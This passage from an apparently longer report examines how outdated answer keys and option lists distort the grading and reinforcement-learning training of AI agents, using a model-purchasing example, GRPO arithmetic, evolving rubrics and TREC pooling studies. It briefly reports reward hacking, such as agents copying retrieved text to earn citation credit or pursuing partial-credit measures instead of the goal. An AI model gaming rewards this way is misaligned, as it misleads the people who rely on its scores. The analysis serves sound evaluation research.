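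In the public reviews of the paper by Jiang and colleagues, one reviewer objected that the headline figures cover only the time-sensitive questions. Multiplying the drift scores by the share of such questions, the reviewer found that outdated answers made up 0.8% of TriviaQA and 8.8% of BoolQ, and less than 3.2% of three of the five benchmarks. Jiang and colleagues replied that the harm occurs within the time-sensitive questions and should not be measured against the whole benchmark. The reviewer's method is the right one for estimating how far off GPT-4o-mini's overall score on Natural Questions is, and by that method false penalties lower the score by about 2.5 points. For deciding whether to trust a mark on a question about current events, the paper's figures are more appropriate.

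### What carries over to decisions

The reviewer's objection is weaker for option lists. Most trivia questions have answers that never change, but almost any list with prices is time-sensitive, so a test consisting only of purchasing decisions would have few stable items to dilute the errors. But many changes to a list don't change which option is best. If the in-house model in the running example became $100 cheaper, the list would be stale, but Opus 5.5 would still be the right choice.

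The percentages do not carry over to decisions, partly because a decision may have several acceptable answers, while a factual question usually has one current answer. Suppose the company accepts any option that costs at most 25% more than the cheapest. Opus 5 then passes on both the August list and the correct one, so its false reward disappears. The in-house model now gets a false reward, because its cost is within 25% of the cheapest on the August list but 50% above the true minimum. An agent that chose Opus 5.5 still fails, whatever the price tolerance, because Opus 5.5 isn't on the August list.

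A fixed answer key can reject correct answers when a programming problem has more than one. *BigO(Bench)* cites an analysis of 10,166 programming problems in which the tests for more than 4,000 rejected almost every correct solution. Some of those tests were wrong, and others accepted only one output where the problem allowed several.

The question-answering results depend heavily on what each model had memorised, but an agent that can search may find a product released long after its training ended. The agent's risk of false penalties therefore depends on how well it searches as well as on how recent its training data are.

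Outdated source material can also make an agent's answers outdated. Each BoolQ question comes with a supporting passage, and some passages are out of date. When Jiang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the passages along with the questions, its gap went from +4.4 points to −14.9 because its answers moved towards the stored key. An agent that chooses from an old catalogue would probably agree with an old list in the same way, and would get a high score for a choice that was no longer the best.

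## What training against a stale list teaches an agent

A wrong score in a test misleads the people who read the results, but in training it also changes the agent. Reinforcement learning scores an agent's attempts at tasks and adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely, so an agent trained on scores from a stale list learns the list's errors.

### From scores to updates

One widely used method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), has the agent attempt the same task several times and compares each attempt with the others. Tian, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *RARE*, give the formula for an attempt's advantage, which sets the direction and strength of its effect on the model:

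advantage = (attempt's score − group mean) ÷ (group's standard deviation + ε)

The tiny constant ε prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes the steps in an attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

Suppose the agent in the running example makes eight attempts at the decision of 5 October. In six it chooses Claude Opus 5, and in the other two it finds and chooses Claude Opus 5.5. The table uses the same cost-ratio scores as before.

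| Choice | Attempts | Score on the August list | Advantage on the August list | Score on the correct list | Advantage on the correct list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 6 | 1 | +0.58 | 0.80 | −0.58 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2 | 0 | −1.73 | 1 | +1.73 |

The August scores have a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct scores have a mean of 0.85 and a standard deviation of 0.087. The update is equally strong in both cases, but the August list reverses its sign, so training pushes the agent away from the cheaper model.

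The strength is the same because dividing by the standard deviation removes the effect of the gap's size. When a group has only two different scores, the advantages depend only on how many attempts got each one. If Opus 5.5 had cost $1,980 a month, just $20 less than Opus 5, the correct scores would have been 1 and 0.99, and the advantages would still have been +1.73 and −0.58. When fewer attempts make a discovery, the advantage for each of them is also further from zero. If only one of the eight attempts had found Opus 5.5, its advantage on the August list would have been −2.65.

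The same division cancels some errors that distort test scores. When the agent chooses one of the three listed options in every attempt, the August list inflates all the scores by 25%, but the advantages are the same as on a correct list. A missing option therefore affects the update only if the agent finds it in at least one attempt. Obsolete entries do the most damage when they look like the best choice. If Anthropic had withdrawn Opus 5 in September, training on the August list would still have pushed the agent towards it.

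### Why the agent may stop looking

GRPO normally applies an attempt's advantage to everything the model wrote during that attempt. Penalizing the choice of Opus 5.5 therefore also penalizes the search for recent releases and the cost comparison that led to that choice, while an agent that names Opus 5 from memory gets full marks.

From one task, the agent might learn only to avoid Opus 5.5. Over thousands of tasks with different missing options, the agent found and chose something newer than the list in all the penalised attempts. Searches that lead to listed options still earn credit, so the agent might keep searching but learn to distrust anything recent. Nobody seems to have tested which of these habits would form.

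Rewards for final answers can change how an agent searches. *Can LLMs Time Travel?* (2026) describes a legal search agent whose training questions depended on dates. Over 112 training steps, the number of its searches that mentioned a time rose from about 100 to more than 250, although the training gave no direct instruction on how to word a search. Training against a stale list could discourage a useful habit like this one by the same process, but this is an inference.

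A habit lost in this way may be hard to restore. Once the agent chooses Opus 5 in all eight attempts, the scores are identical and every advantage is zero. Correcting the list then changes the eight scores from 1 to 0.8, but the advantages stay at zero. The agent has to choose Opus 5.5 again by chance before training can reward that choice. *Explore More, Drift Less* (2026) warns that repeated optimisation can narrow the range of things an agent tries, and penalises moving away from the original model to preserve that range. It also rewards only fully correct attempts, because partial credit can lead an agent to pursue the measure instead of the goal. An all-or-nothing reward would not help here, because an attempt that chose Opus 5.5 would still fail against the August list.

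Suppose that on every task two of the eight attempts find a newer, cheaper option, with the same costs as in the running example. Training on a stale list then discourages choosing the new option exactly as strongly as training on a correct list encourages it, so the overall effect is to discourage it when more than half the lists are stale. If the method subtracted the mean but did not divide by the standard deviation, the new option's advantage would be −0.75 on a stale list and +0.15 on a correct one, and training would discourage the new option overall when more than one list in six was stale. In this example, the division makes training more tolerant of stale lists, even though it also gives trivial cost differences full weight. This tolerance doesn't help with the newest options, because lists compiled on the same day all lack everything released afterwards.

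### Outdated answers in the training of search agents

Search agents trained on factual questions face a related problem. Search-R1, for example, learned by answering questions from existing datasets using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) argue in *SearchGym* that such training suffers from outdated information, ambiguous questions and stored answers that conflict with the documents. Agents can lose reward for correct reasoning and gain it for invented answers that happen to match the stored ones. In Search-R1's public training logs, the reward became erratic and then collapsed after about 160 steps, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to poor data. They trained their own agent in an artificial world of about 3,600 fictional entities, where no answer can go out of date, and its reward rose steadily.

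This comparison does not isolate outdated answers. The two agents trained on different questions and documents, and outdated information was only one of the faults in the older data. The training method may also have mattered. With the same base model, Search-R1 averaged 52.6% on seven benchmarks when trained with an alternative to GRPO called PPO, and 39.7% when trained with GRPO. (With an instruction-tuned version of the model, GRPO did slightly better.)

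The same paper reports results for two versions of another agent, ASearcher, one trained on stored pages and one on the live web. Training on the live web did not reliably produce a better agent. The live-web version scored higher on GAIA, a benchmark of research tasks (38.8% to 26.2%), but lower on a similar benchmark, xbench-DeepSearch (32.0% to 43.0%).

### Rubrics that follow the agent's discoveries

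One possible remedy is to revise the criteria during training. Shao and colleagues did this for DR Tulu, their research agent. Before training, a language model reads web search results for each question and writes initial criteria, which stay in use throughout. At each training step, the agent writes several reports on a question. The language model reads these reports, the search results behind them and the existing criteria, then proposes up to five more. Some reward facts or strengths that the existing criteria missed, and others penalise faults, such as copying retrieved text word for word to earn credit for citations. The program then drops any added criterion on which all the reports scored the same, and keeps those whose scores have the highest standard deviation.

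In the running example, the two attempts that found Opus 5.5 would also have found its price, so the language model could add a criterion that rewards choosing it. But if an initial criterion rewarded "Opus 5, the cheapest suitable option", that criterion would remain and offset some or all of the new credit. The ranking wouldn't reliably remove a false criterion added later, because it measures how much the attempts differ, not whether the criterion is true. A false criterion that six of eight attempts meet has a high standard deviation of 0.43. The program would be sure to drop it only when all the attempts met it or none did, and by then the agent might have learned the error.

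Shao and colleagues compared three kinds of fixed rubric over 500 training steps. The starting model averaged 54.7 on four benchmarks. After training, that average rose to 54.8 with one general rubric for every question, 55.6 with criteria written from a language model's own knowledge, and 56.7 with criteria written after a web search. Nearly all the improvement came from one benchmark of questions about scientific literature. On the other three, no fixed rubric raised the score by more than 0.4 points.

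Searching made the criteria more specific. About 56% of the search-based criteria stated concretely what a report should contain, compared with 22% of those written from the model's own knowledge. Specific criteria are harder to satisfy with a vague answer, but they also contain more facts that can go out of date.

In a longer comparison of 2,500 steps, average performance was up to 2 points lower when training used only the initial search-based criteria than when the criteria evolved, and the gap widened as training went on. The experiment tested criteria that lagged behind the agent's discoveries, but not criteria made false by a changed price or a withdrawn product. A missing entry could also do more harm when an agent must choose one supplier. A research report can include a new finding and still meet every old criterion, but the agent has to give up the listed supplier to choose a new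 one.

### Feedback that falls behind an improving agent

Feedback can also go out of date because the agent improves and starts to make different mistakes. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When the Critic Falls Behind* without retraining the model. Their method, RuHarness, repeatedly edits the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and stopping rules around the model. A rubric of the agent's common failings guides the edits, and the method keeps an edit only if it improves results on separate validation tasks. The table gives average scores across five kinds of task for agents built on the Qwen3.5-35B-A3B model.

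| Version | Tasks used to improve the harness | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent | 54.6 | 44.2 |
| Edits without a rubric | 57.1 | 45.8 |
| Edits with a frozen rubric | 56.5 | 44.4 |
| Edits with an evolving rubric | 62.4 | 53.7 |

On unseen tasks, the evolving rubric beat the frozen one in all five areas. The evidence that a frozen rubric is worse than none is weaker. The frozen rubric's average was lower because of office work and coding, but it did better than using no rubric in the other three areas. In the office tasks, it also caught a shrinking share of the agent's current failures as the edits accumulated.

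In *No More Stale Feedback*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested how frozen feedback affects reinforcement learning. They trained an agent alongside a critic, a language model that comments on the agent's attempts so that it can try again, then repeated the training with the critic frozen. Freezing the critic lowered the average score of an agent built on Qwen2.5-7B by 6.0 points. For an agent built on Qwen3-4B, the paper reports an average drop of 9.25 points, but its scores for the four test environments imply 8.3. In WebShop, a simulated online shop and the environment most like a purchasing decision, the Qwen3-4B agent's score fell from 90.0 to 83.6, slightly above the 82.4 it reached with GRPO and no critic. In simulated science experiments, both agents did worse with a frozen critic than with none.

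In both studies, the feedback went out of date while the test of success stayed the same. Updating the feedback would not correct a stale list. Li and colleagues reward their critic for raising the agent's score, and they acknowledge that a biased scoring model could mislead both critic and agent. If the scores came from the August list, a good critic would learn to recommend Opus 5. Validation tasks graded against that list would also favour a harness that ignored new releases.

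Evolving rubrics don't always help, either. When Tian and colleagues adapted DR Tulu's method to writing video scripts, it averaged 70.4, compared with 72.0 for fixed rubrics written for each request. Their own method reached 75.8 by replacing only criteria that every attempt fully met. *EvoRubric* (2026) reports almost no difference between fixed rubrics and externally evolving ones, with scores of 52.90 and 53.19 in one set of results and 59.05 and 59.07 in another.

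In *DEEPRUBRIC*, Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2026) used fixed rubrics to train an agent that roughly matched DR Tulu. By their count, it needed about a thirteenth as much computing time for reinforcement learning. They drew the questions, the criteria and the documents that the agent searched during training from the same stored collections. A fixed rubric is much safer in this setup because the documents don't change either.

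### Whether evolving rubrics reinforce old habits

Rubrics built from an agent's own attempts may drift towards what the agent already does. If every attempt compares the same three suppliers, the new criteria may reward better comparisons of those three and never mention a fourth. Shao and colleagues similarly object that methods that generate criteria by comparing attempts, without a search, exploit what the model already knows and do not explore new knowledge.

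Their answer is to base the criteria on retrieved evidence. They also show that new criteria can discourage an agent's unwanted habits. When they trained an agent on a single request for a survey paper, some attempts included irrelevant Python code. The evolving rubric added a penalty for this code, and it became less common.

Other methods guard against drift by keeping part of the grading fixed. *EvoRubric* does not change its base rubrics, its grader or the component that checks new criteria. Chen and colleagues keep the task's objective fixed and use the separate validation tasks to choose edits. They also hide the final result from the language model that checks an attempt against the rubric, so the model must judge the agent's behaviour.

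These safeguards work only if the fixed part is correct, and a reference option set can go out of date. Criteria based on retrieved evidence can also miss options, because after the initial search DR Tulu's new evidence comes from the agent's own searches. If an agent has stopped looking for new releases, its search results may never mention Opus 5.5, and a rubric rebuilt from them would omit it too. The grader needs a search independent of the agent to find such an option, and someone must then decide whether it belongs on the list.

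## Which date the grader should apply

Whether an option belongs on the list depends on the date. Anthropic put Claude Opus 5.5 on sale on 22 September 2026, so it belongs on a list for 5 October but not on one for 5 September. A grader could use the list date (the last day every entry was accurate), the decision date (when the agent chose) or the grading date (when the grader computes the score).

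### Lists that are too old or too new

A list older than the decision lacks options that the agent could have chosen, as in the running example. With a newer list, the grader blames the agent for passing over options that were not yet available.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon shows how this could happen. Google announced it on 30 September but at first gave only selected partners access. In mid-October it opened the model to developers at introductory prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Engadget's *Google's Gemini 4 Argon is now available in the Gemini app*. At those prices, the contract work in the running example would cost $800 a month. Google doubled both prices on 1 December, according to Faisal's (2026) *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End*. That brings the monthly cost to $1,600, the same as for Opus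 5.5.

The table gives the cost-ratio score of an agent that chose Opus 5.5 on 5 October. It assumes that Argon is the only new model that meets the company's quality floor and that the price of Opus 5.5 stays the same.

| Date of the list | Cheapest option on it | Score for choosing Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 31 August | Opus 5, $2,000 | 0 (unlisted) |
| 5 October | Opus 5.5, $1,600 | 1 |
| 20 October | Argon, $800 | 0.5 |
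| 5 December | Argon and Opus 5.5, both $1,600 | 1 |

The agent made the best choice available, so the correct score is 1. The December list gives that score only because Google's price rise happened to cancel the error.

A newer list can also make a true statement look false. An agent that quoted Argon at $2 and $10 in November was right, but a grader with December prices would deduct marks for misquoting.

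### Why the decision date governs

In ex ante grading, the list should contain the options that were available on the date of the decision, because an agent can't order a product that isn't on sale. This is an argument from principle, and nobody seems to have published an experiment that grades the same decisions under different date rules.

Helzner makes a related argument about keys that record how decisions turned out. An agent that uses its information well may score poorly against such a key, and a careless one may score well, because the key reflects different information from the agent's. A list newer than the decision has the same fault, even if it contains no outcomes. The October list in the table contains only true statements about products and prices, but the agent could not have acted on the one about Argon.

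Testing an agent's choices for consistency, as Helzner does, has the same problem. Helzner's model takes the alternatives available in each decision as input and estimates how strongly the agent's choices favour those with higher expected utility. If someone wrongly marked Argon as available on 5 October, an agent that always picked the best option available would appear to have passed over a better one, and the estimate would probably be too low.

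The grader can still use evidence that emerged after the decision, as long as it shows what was available on the decision date. If the list's maintainers learn on 12 October that Opus 5.5 has been on sale since September, the grader should count it as an option for a decision made on 5 October. The grader should not count Argon if they learn that it went on sale in mid-October, because the agent could not have bought it on the 5th.

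### Announced options and known changes

On 5 October, the company in the running example knew about Argon but could not buy it. Google was vetting organisations for early access and barred those it accepted from reselling or sharing the model, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. Google had not set a date for a public release. A list for this company should therefore mark Argon as not yet on sale, but a list for one of Google's partners should count it as available.

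The wider release came about a week later, but the agent could not have known that. Google had held the model back over concerns about misuse, according to dpa-AFX's *Google Begins Gemini 4 Argon Rollout With Access Limited To Paying Users* (2026), and such a delay could have lasted months.

Sometimes the best option is to wait. Suppose a company needs a year of contract review from 1 October. A supplier charges $2,000 a month, fixed for a year, but has announced a price of $1,800 a month for customers who sign from 1 November. Signing at once costs $24,000. Paying staff $3,000 to review the October contracts, then using the supplier for the other 11 months, costs $22,800. The reference option set should therefore include "wait until November", and an agent that signs at once has a regret of $1,200.

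On 5 October, the case for waiting for Argon was much weaker. Google had already said that the price would later rise to $4 and $20, so any saving over Opus 5.5 would be temporary, and the agent didn't know when the saving would begin. The company also pays by the token, so it could use Opus 5.5 in the meantime and switch later.

Known changes also affect the value of options that are already on sale. Suppose an agent chose a model on 1 November for the next 12 months, and Google had already announced that Argon's introductory prices would end on 30 November. Argon would cost $800 for the first month and $1,600 for each of the other 11, or $18,400 in total, against $19,200 for Opus 5.5. The saving would be $800, and the cost of switching models could use it up. A grader that applied the 1 November prices to the whole year would put the saving at $9,600. The grader should therefore value each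 option over the whole period that the decision covers, allowing for changes that were public by the decision date.

The same approach works for adopted rules that are not yet in force. For a customer that can fine-tune OpenAI's models only until 6 January 2027, a plan made in October 2026 to train a model once in November is valid, but a plan to retrain it every three months is not, because OpenAI will refuse the second job. Likewise, if a government rule will ban an option from a later date, the grader should accept plans that use the option before that date and reject plans that depend on it afterwards.

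### Prices that change during a task

Some tasks last long enough for the options to change before the agent finishes. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) quotes a developer at the software company Clio who left Opus 5.5 working unattended for over 18 hours.

In such a task, the decision date should be the moment when the agent commits by placing an order or handing in a recommendation, because until then it can still choose something else. Suppose the agent reads the price of Opus 5.5 at the start. Six hours later Anthropic raises the price without notice, which brings the monthly cost to $2,200. After 18 hours the agent recommends Opus 5.5. Opus 5 is now cheaper at $2,000, so the agent has a regret of $200. Grading against the new price is fair when the agent can check it again in seconds. If a supplier needs a week to prepare a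 new quote, the grader should accept the latest quote that the agent could reasonably have had.

An agent that makes several commitments in one task has a decision date for each. If it books a flight in the second hour and a hotel in the tenth, the grader needs a list of the flights available when the agent booked the flight and the hotels available when it booked the hotel.

Two agents can also have different decision dates for the same task. In one test that Help Net Security describes, Opus 5.5 audited and fixed a codebase in less than three hours, while Opus 5 took more than 20. If two agents with those speeds had started choosing a model at noon on 30 November, the faster one would have finished before Google's price rise and the slower one after it. The grader should compare each agent with the options available when it finished. If the slower agent's delay cost the user money, the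 grader should score that under a separate criterion.

### Options the agent could hardly have found

An agent with web access should have been able to find Opus 5.5 easily by 5 October. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) is dated 22 September, and Franzen (2026) reported the release and its price the same day in *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks*.

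Other facts are less prominent. CafeF's Vietnamese news report *Điều Google làm khiến giá Gemini AI tăng gấp đôi* (2026) says that Google gave the date of the coming price rise in a footnote when it opened Gemini 4 Carbon, another model in the same family, to developers on 10 November. But Faisal notes that Google's pricing page also labelled the prices as introductory and gave the date of the rise. An agent that relied on the headline would have missed the change but could have found it on the pricing page, and most graders would probably call checking that page a reasonable search.

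Some options would not turn up in any reasonable search. Suppose a small firm offers to review the contracts for $1,400 a month but doesn't advertise and gives quotes only to people who phone. Should the grader count that offer?

There are good reasons to count every option that was available. The company pays the extra cost whether or not the agent could have avoided it. Graders can also check availability against dated records, whereas they have to judge how much searching is reasonable. Searching is part of the agent's job, so a grader that excuses too many missed options would reward agents that barely look.

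Ex ante grading supports counting only the options an agent could have discovered. An agent can't choose something it had no realistic way of finding, so marking it down for missing the small firm would be grading its luck. Strict marking could also encourage agents to keep searching long after further searching is likely to cost more than it saves. This matters less in GRPO training, because an option that no attempt finds leaves the advantages unchanged.

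A grader can keep both figures by splitting regret into two parts:

regret = [V(best available) − V(best discoverable)] + [V(best discoverable) − V(chosen)]

If the agent chose Opus 5 at $2,000, its full regret is $600 a month, which is how much the company could have saved. No reasonable search would have closed the $200 gap between the small firm and Opus 5.5, so only the other $400 should count against the agent.

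The split requires a standard for "discoverable". The grader could give several independent searchers the same tools and a fixed amount of time, limit them to pages published by the decision date, and count an option as discoverable if most of them find it. Searchers should get more time when the stakes are higher. The standard should also be the same for every agent in a comparison. If the grader counted only what each agent's own tools could reach, an agent with a poor search tool would get an easier test.

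### A record with two periods

To apply the decision date, a grader needs to know what was true on that date, even if the list's keepers found out later. A bitemporal table makes this possible by giving every row two periods. *Temporal Data Management* (Jensen and Snodgrass, 1999) calls them valid time, when a fact is true in the world, and transaction time, when the fact is current in the database. *Temporal Features in SQL:2011* (Kulkarni and Michels, 2012) gives their names in the 2011 edition of SQL, the standard language for querying databases, as application time and system time.

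Valid time can be in the future. According to CafeF, the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash will double to $1.50 and $7.50 on 1 January 2027, and a keeper could already enter the new price in December 2026. Transaction time only moves forward, and the database can fill it in automatically.

The next table shows the running example in this form. It assumes the keepers found Opus 5.5 on 12 October and added it that day. "Open" means the period has no known end. The other three options may have been available before 31 August, but the keepers had not checked.

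| Option | Monthly cost | True in the world | On the keepers' record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual review | $3,000 | 31 August – open | 31 August – open |
| In-house model | $2,400 | 31 August – open | 31 August – open |
| Claude Opus 5 | $2,000 | 31 August – open | 31 August – open |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $1,600 | 22 September – open | 12 October – open |

A grader working on 20 October finds what was available on 5 October by selecting the rows currently on record that were true on the 5th. All four qualify, and Opus 5.5 is the cheapest.

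To find what was on the list on 5 October, the grader selects the rows that were on record that day. Only three of the four rows qualify, and Opus 5 is the cheapest of them. The agent's score should come from all four rows. The three rows show why a grader that ran on 6 October would have given an agent 0 for choosing Opus 5.5.

The row for Opus 5 stays open because Anthropic kept the model in service after releasing Opus 5.5. Anthropic sends some biology requests from Opus 5.5 to Opus 5, according to Digital Trends' *Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 with Fable 5.1 level performance*.

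Neither period shows when an agent could first have learned of an option. The keepers recorded Opus 5.5 on 12 October, but Anthropic had announced it on 22 September. Keepers should therefore also store the public announcement date. Jensen and Snodgrass are unsure whether databases should have built-in support for a third kind of time, because its meaning varies between applications, but keepers need only an ordinary extra column.

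### Adding corrections without erasing the old entry

In an ordinary price table, an update destroys the old price, as ITPro Today's *BiTemporal Design* points out. Keepers of a bitemporal table leave the old row in place and add new ones. Suppose they learn on 20 October that the in-house model has cost $2,100 a month since 15 September, not $2,400. They make three changes:

1. They close the old row's period on record at 20 October.
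2. They add a row with the cost of $2,400, true from 31 August to 15 September.
3. They add a row with the cost of $2,100, true from 15 September onwards.

A grader can now find both the correct cost on 5 October ($2,100) and the cost listed that day ($2,400). If the keepers had overwritten the old figure, nobody could explain the marks from before 20 October or why rescoring old runs changed a score. Jensen and Snodgrass note that applications demanding accountability rely on transaction time, and financial databases often keep separate time records for a similar reason.

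Overwriting can also make an agent's sound plan look like a mistake. Anthropic planned to raise the price of Claude Sonnet 5 from $2 and $10 to $3 and $15 on 1 September 2026. On 10 August it cancelled the rise and updated the prices in its launch post, *Claude Sonnet 5*. A changelog at the end of the post records the original plan, but someone updating the option set would miss it if they copied only the main text.

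An agent might choose a model on 1 August for work starting in September, with the token volumes from the running example. If it expected Sonnet 5 to cost $1,200 a month, it would pick an equally good model at $1,000. If Sonnet 5 ended up costing $800, a grader with only the final prices would record a regret of $200, even though the choice was right when the agent made it.

In a bitemporal table, the planned price has its own row, with a valid period that starts on 1 September and a period on record that ends on 10 August. The price never took effect, but the grader needs the row to judge the agent's choice. The grader should use the latest record for options on sale on the decision date, and what was public on that date for future changes. If the keepers recorded an announcement late, the grader should use the announcement date, because the agent could have read the news before it was recorded.

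## How to score an option that is not on the list

Once someone has recorded a missing option in a bitemporal table, a grader can score old decisions correctly. But often the grader first sees the option in the agent's answer and has to decide how to score it. People who test search engines have had a similar problem for decades, because nobody can read every document in a large collection to find out which ones answer a query. Their experiments are the best available evidence on what happens when a grader treats everything unlisted as wrong. This evidence applies only partly to ageing option lists, because most of it concerns lists that were incomplete from the start and drawn from documents that never changed.

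### How search researchers grade with incomplete lists

A test collection for search engines consists of documents, topics to search for, and human judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has built many of them through its Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), where research teams run their systems on the same topics. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) describes the usual method, called pooling. For each topic, the organisers take the top results, say the first 100, from many of the competing systems and merge them into one pool. A human assessor judges every document in the pool. Nobody judges the documents outside it, and the scoring program counts them as irrelevant.

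Pooling works if good systems put relevant documents near the top and different systems find different ones. It also has to fit a budget. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (Otero, Parapar and Ferro, 2023) points out that taking more results from each system or adding more systems gives the assessors more to read.

A list of suppliers compiled from the answers of several earlier agents would also be a pool, and a grader that gives zero to an unlisted supplier follows the same convention.

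The convention of counting unjudged documents as not relevant can lower a system's score when it returns different documents from those already judged. Lin, Nogueira and Yates (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking*, give the example of a system with eight unjudged documents in its top ten, where at most 20% of the top ten can count as relevant, however good the eight are. They warn that old collections may be biased against new techniques, and that researchers may abandon a promising idea because the available tests can't show its benefit. But they are also suspicious of the opposite convention, which would count every unjudged document as relevant.

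### The TREC-8 test

Voorhees and colleagues tested this worry on TREC-8, a collection of about 525,000 news and government documents with 50 topics. In 1999, assessors judged 86,830 documents from the top 100 results of 71 runs. (A run is the results that one version of a system returns for all the topics.) More than 20 years later, the researchers added two runs from keyword systems and three from neural search systems, which can match a document to a query even when the two use different words. They pooled the top 50 results of these five runs and of 52 old runs that had not contributed to the original pools. Assessors then judged the unjudged documents in this new pool.

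There were 3,842 of these documents, and only 158 (4.1%) were relevant. Voorhees and colleagues ranked all 134 runs twice, with the original judgments and with the expanded ones, and compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

A tau of 1 means the two rankings are identical, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. Tau was 0.9991 when runs were scored by the share of their top ten documents that were relevant. It was 0.9933 with mean average precision, which also depends on how many of the known relevant documents a run finds and how high it ranks them. The 134 runs form 8,911 pairs, of which about 4 changed order under the first measure and about 30 under the second.

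Rankings on single topics were less stable. On topic 432, the assessors added four relevant documents to the 28 already known, and one neural run rose 53 places. Its score rose only from 0.0022 to 0.0188 on a scale from 0 to 1, but most automatic systems scored so low on this topic that the gain was enough to overtake dozens of them.

Scoring an agent's decision is more like scoring a run on a single topic than averaging its scores over 50. No run gained more than 23 relevant documents across all the topics, out of the thousands of results it returned. But an agent that chooses one supplier is graded on that choice alone, so it gets no marks if the supplier is unlisted.

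### What protected the old collection

TREC-8 had deep pools and varied contributors, including teams that searched by hand. The manual runs alone supplied 1,131 of the 4,728 relevant documents in the original judgments. When Voorhees and colleagues removed those documents and tried to find them again with the new runs and the old unpooled ones, they found fewer than 100.

The rankings barely changed even then, with taus of 0.9964 and 0.9818. The manual runs were so much better than the others that they still scored higher on the documents they shared with automatic runs. The automatic runs had mostly not returned the lost documents, so they lost little credit. A list can therefore lack a fifth of the right answers and still rank systems well if few systems find the missing ones. That condition fails when an agent is unusually good at finding new options.

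The result is also weaker than the taus suggest. The neural systems were trained on a different collection and not adjusted for this one, and two of the three ranked below a plain keyword baseline. Better systems might have found more unknown relevant documents. Voorhees and colleagues accept this but think a system is unlikely to be scored very unfairly, because it would have to rank many unknown relevant documents above the known ones on many topics. Otero and colleagues raise a separate problem with tau. Two sets of judgments can rank three systems identically, yet one set may show statistically significant differences between them and the other none. So even when tau is high, an incomplete list may not show whether one system's lead is real or due to chance.

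The main limit of the TREC-8 test here is that its documents were fixed. Every relevant document was already in the collection in 1999, so a deeper pool could have found it. No pool compiled on 31 August, however deep, could have included Claude Opus 5.5, because Anthropic had not yet released it. The TREC-8 test shows that a carefully built list can still work when it is incomplete, but it didn't test whether a list still works after the available options change.

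### The dispute over shallow pools

Most option lists are also much less thorough than TREC-8. In *On the Reliability of Test Collections for Evaluating Systems of Different Types*, Yilmaz, Craswell and colleagues (2020) studied pools made from only the top ten results. They used 43 queries from a 2019 TREC competition that included both keyword and neural systems. They built a pool from a random half of the keyword runs, used it to score the remaining runs, and compared the resulting ranking with the ranking from a pool of all the runs. They did the same with half of the neural runs and repeated each procedure ten times.

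The table gives the average tau for all the test systems together, using a score that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. The last column converts tau into the share of pairs in the wrong order.

| Task | Runs that formed the pool | Tau | Pairs in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding documents | Keyword | 0.676 | 16% |
| Finding documents | Neural | 0.852 | 7% |
| Finding passages | Keyword | 0.612 | 19% |
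| Finding passages | Neural | 0.881 | 6% |

When the score depended only on the position of the first relevant result, the keyword pools ranked all the systems no better than chance. Yilmaz and colleagues warn that a researcher using such a pool might wrongly conclude that a neural system is worse than a keyword one.

Part of the gap may come from the number of runs. Each task had only 11 keyword runs, so a pool made from half of them used five or six, while a pool made from half of the neural runs used about 13. Yilmaz and colleagues acknowledge that more runs, and more varied ones, might have made the pools more reliable. But the number of runs can't explain the whole gap, because the same keyword pools ranked other keyword systems better than neural ones. In the passage task, the taus were 0.789 for keyword systems and 0.574 for neural ones.

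Voorhees and colleagues attribute the conflict between the two studies to the quality of the pools, since Yilmaz and colleagues deliberately studied shallow ones. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST itself discourages using a TREC collection from 2021, because the set of documents had grown so much that the pools no longer covered it fairly.

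A list of three suppliers that one person compiled in an afternoon is a very shallow pool with a single contributor. The findings of Yilmaz and colleagues are the better guide for such a list, and a grader should expect scores to be too low for agents that search differently from the compiler.

### A collection that changed between rounds

TREC-COVID, a 2020 evaluation of search engines for coronavirus research, comes closer to the problem of ageing. Roberts, Alam and colleagues (2021) describe its five rounds, held between April and July, in *Searching for Scientific Evidence in a Pandemic*. Between the first round and the last, the collection grew from 51,103 articles to 191,175, and the number of topics rose from 30 to 50.

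The organisers published their judgments after each round so that teams could learn from them. To stop teams from earning credit for answers they had already seen, the organisers removed every previously judged document from each team's results in the next round and scored the rest against new judgments only. This method, residual collection scoring, suits a search engine that should keep finding more articles. It would be a poor way to grade purchases, because the best supplier is often already well known, and removing it would change the task from finding the best supplier to finding the best of those not yet judged.

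The organisers' method of maintaining their judgments applies better to option lists. About 7,000 articles disappeared from the collection between the releases of 1 May and 19 May, and assessors had already judged about 600 of them. The organisers removed judgments for articles no longer in the collection, since systems would otherwise have lost marks for failing to return "phantom documents". They also had assessors look again at articles whose text had changed. About 2,000 of the 7,000 had only received a new identifier, as can happen when a journal publishes a preprint. Products on an option list can likewise be withdrawn, changed or renamed.

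New articles still had to enter through the pools, which were shallow. In the first round, the assessors saw only the top seven results from one run per team. Roberts and colleagues acknowledge that runs that hadn't contributed were at a disadvantage, but they also report that the rankings were stable in a later analysis. The first round had 56 teams, so the variety of contributors may have made up for the lack of depth.

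The final collection holds 69,318 judgments, which would take about 1,400 hours to make at the organisers' planning figure of 50 articles an hour.

### Four rules for an unlisted option

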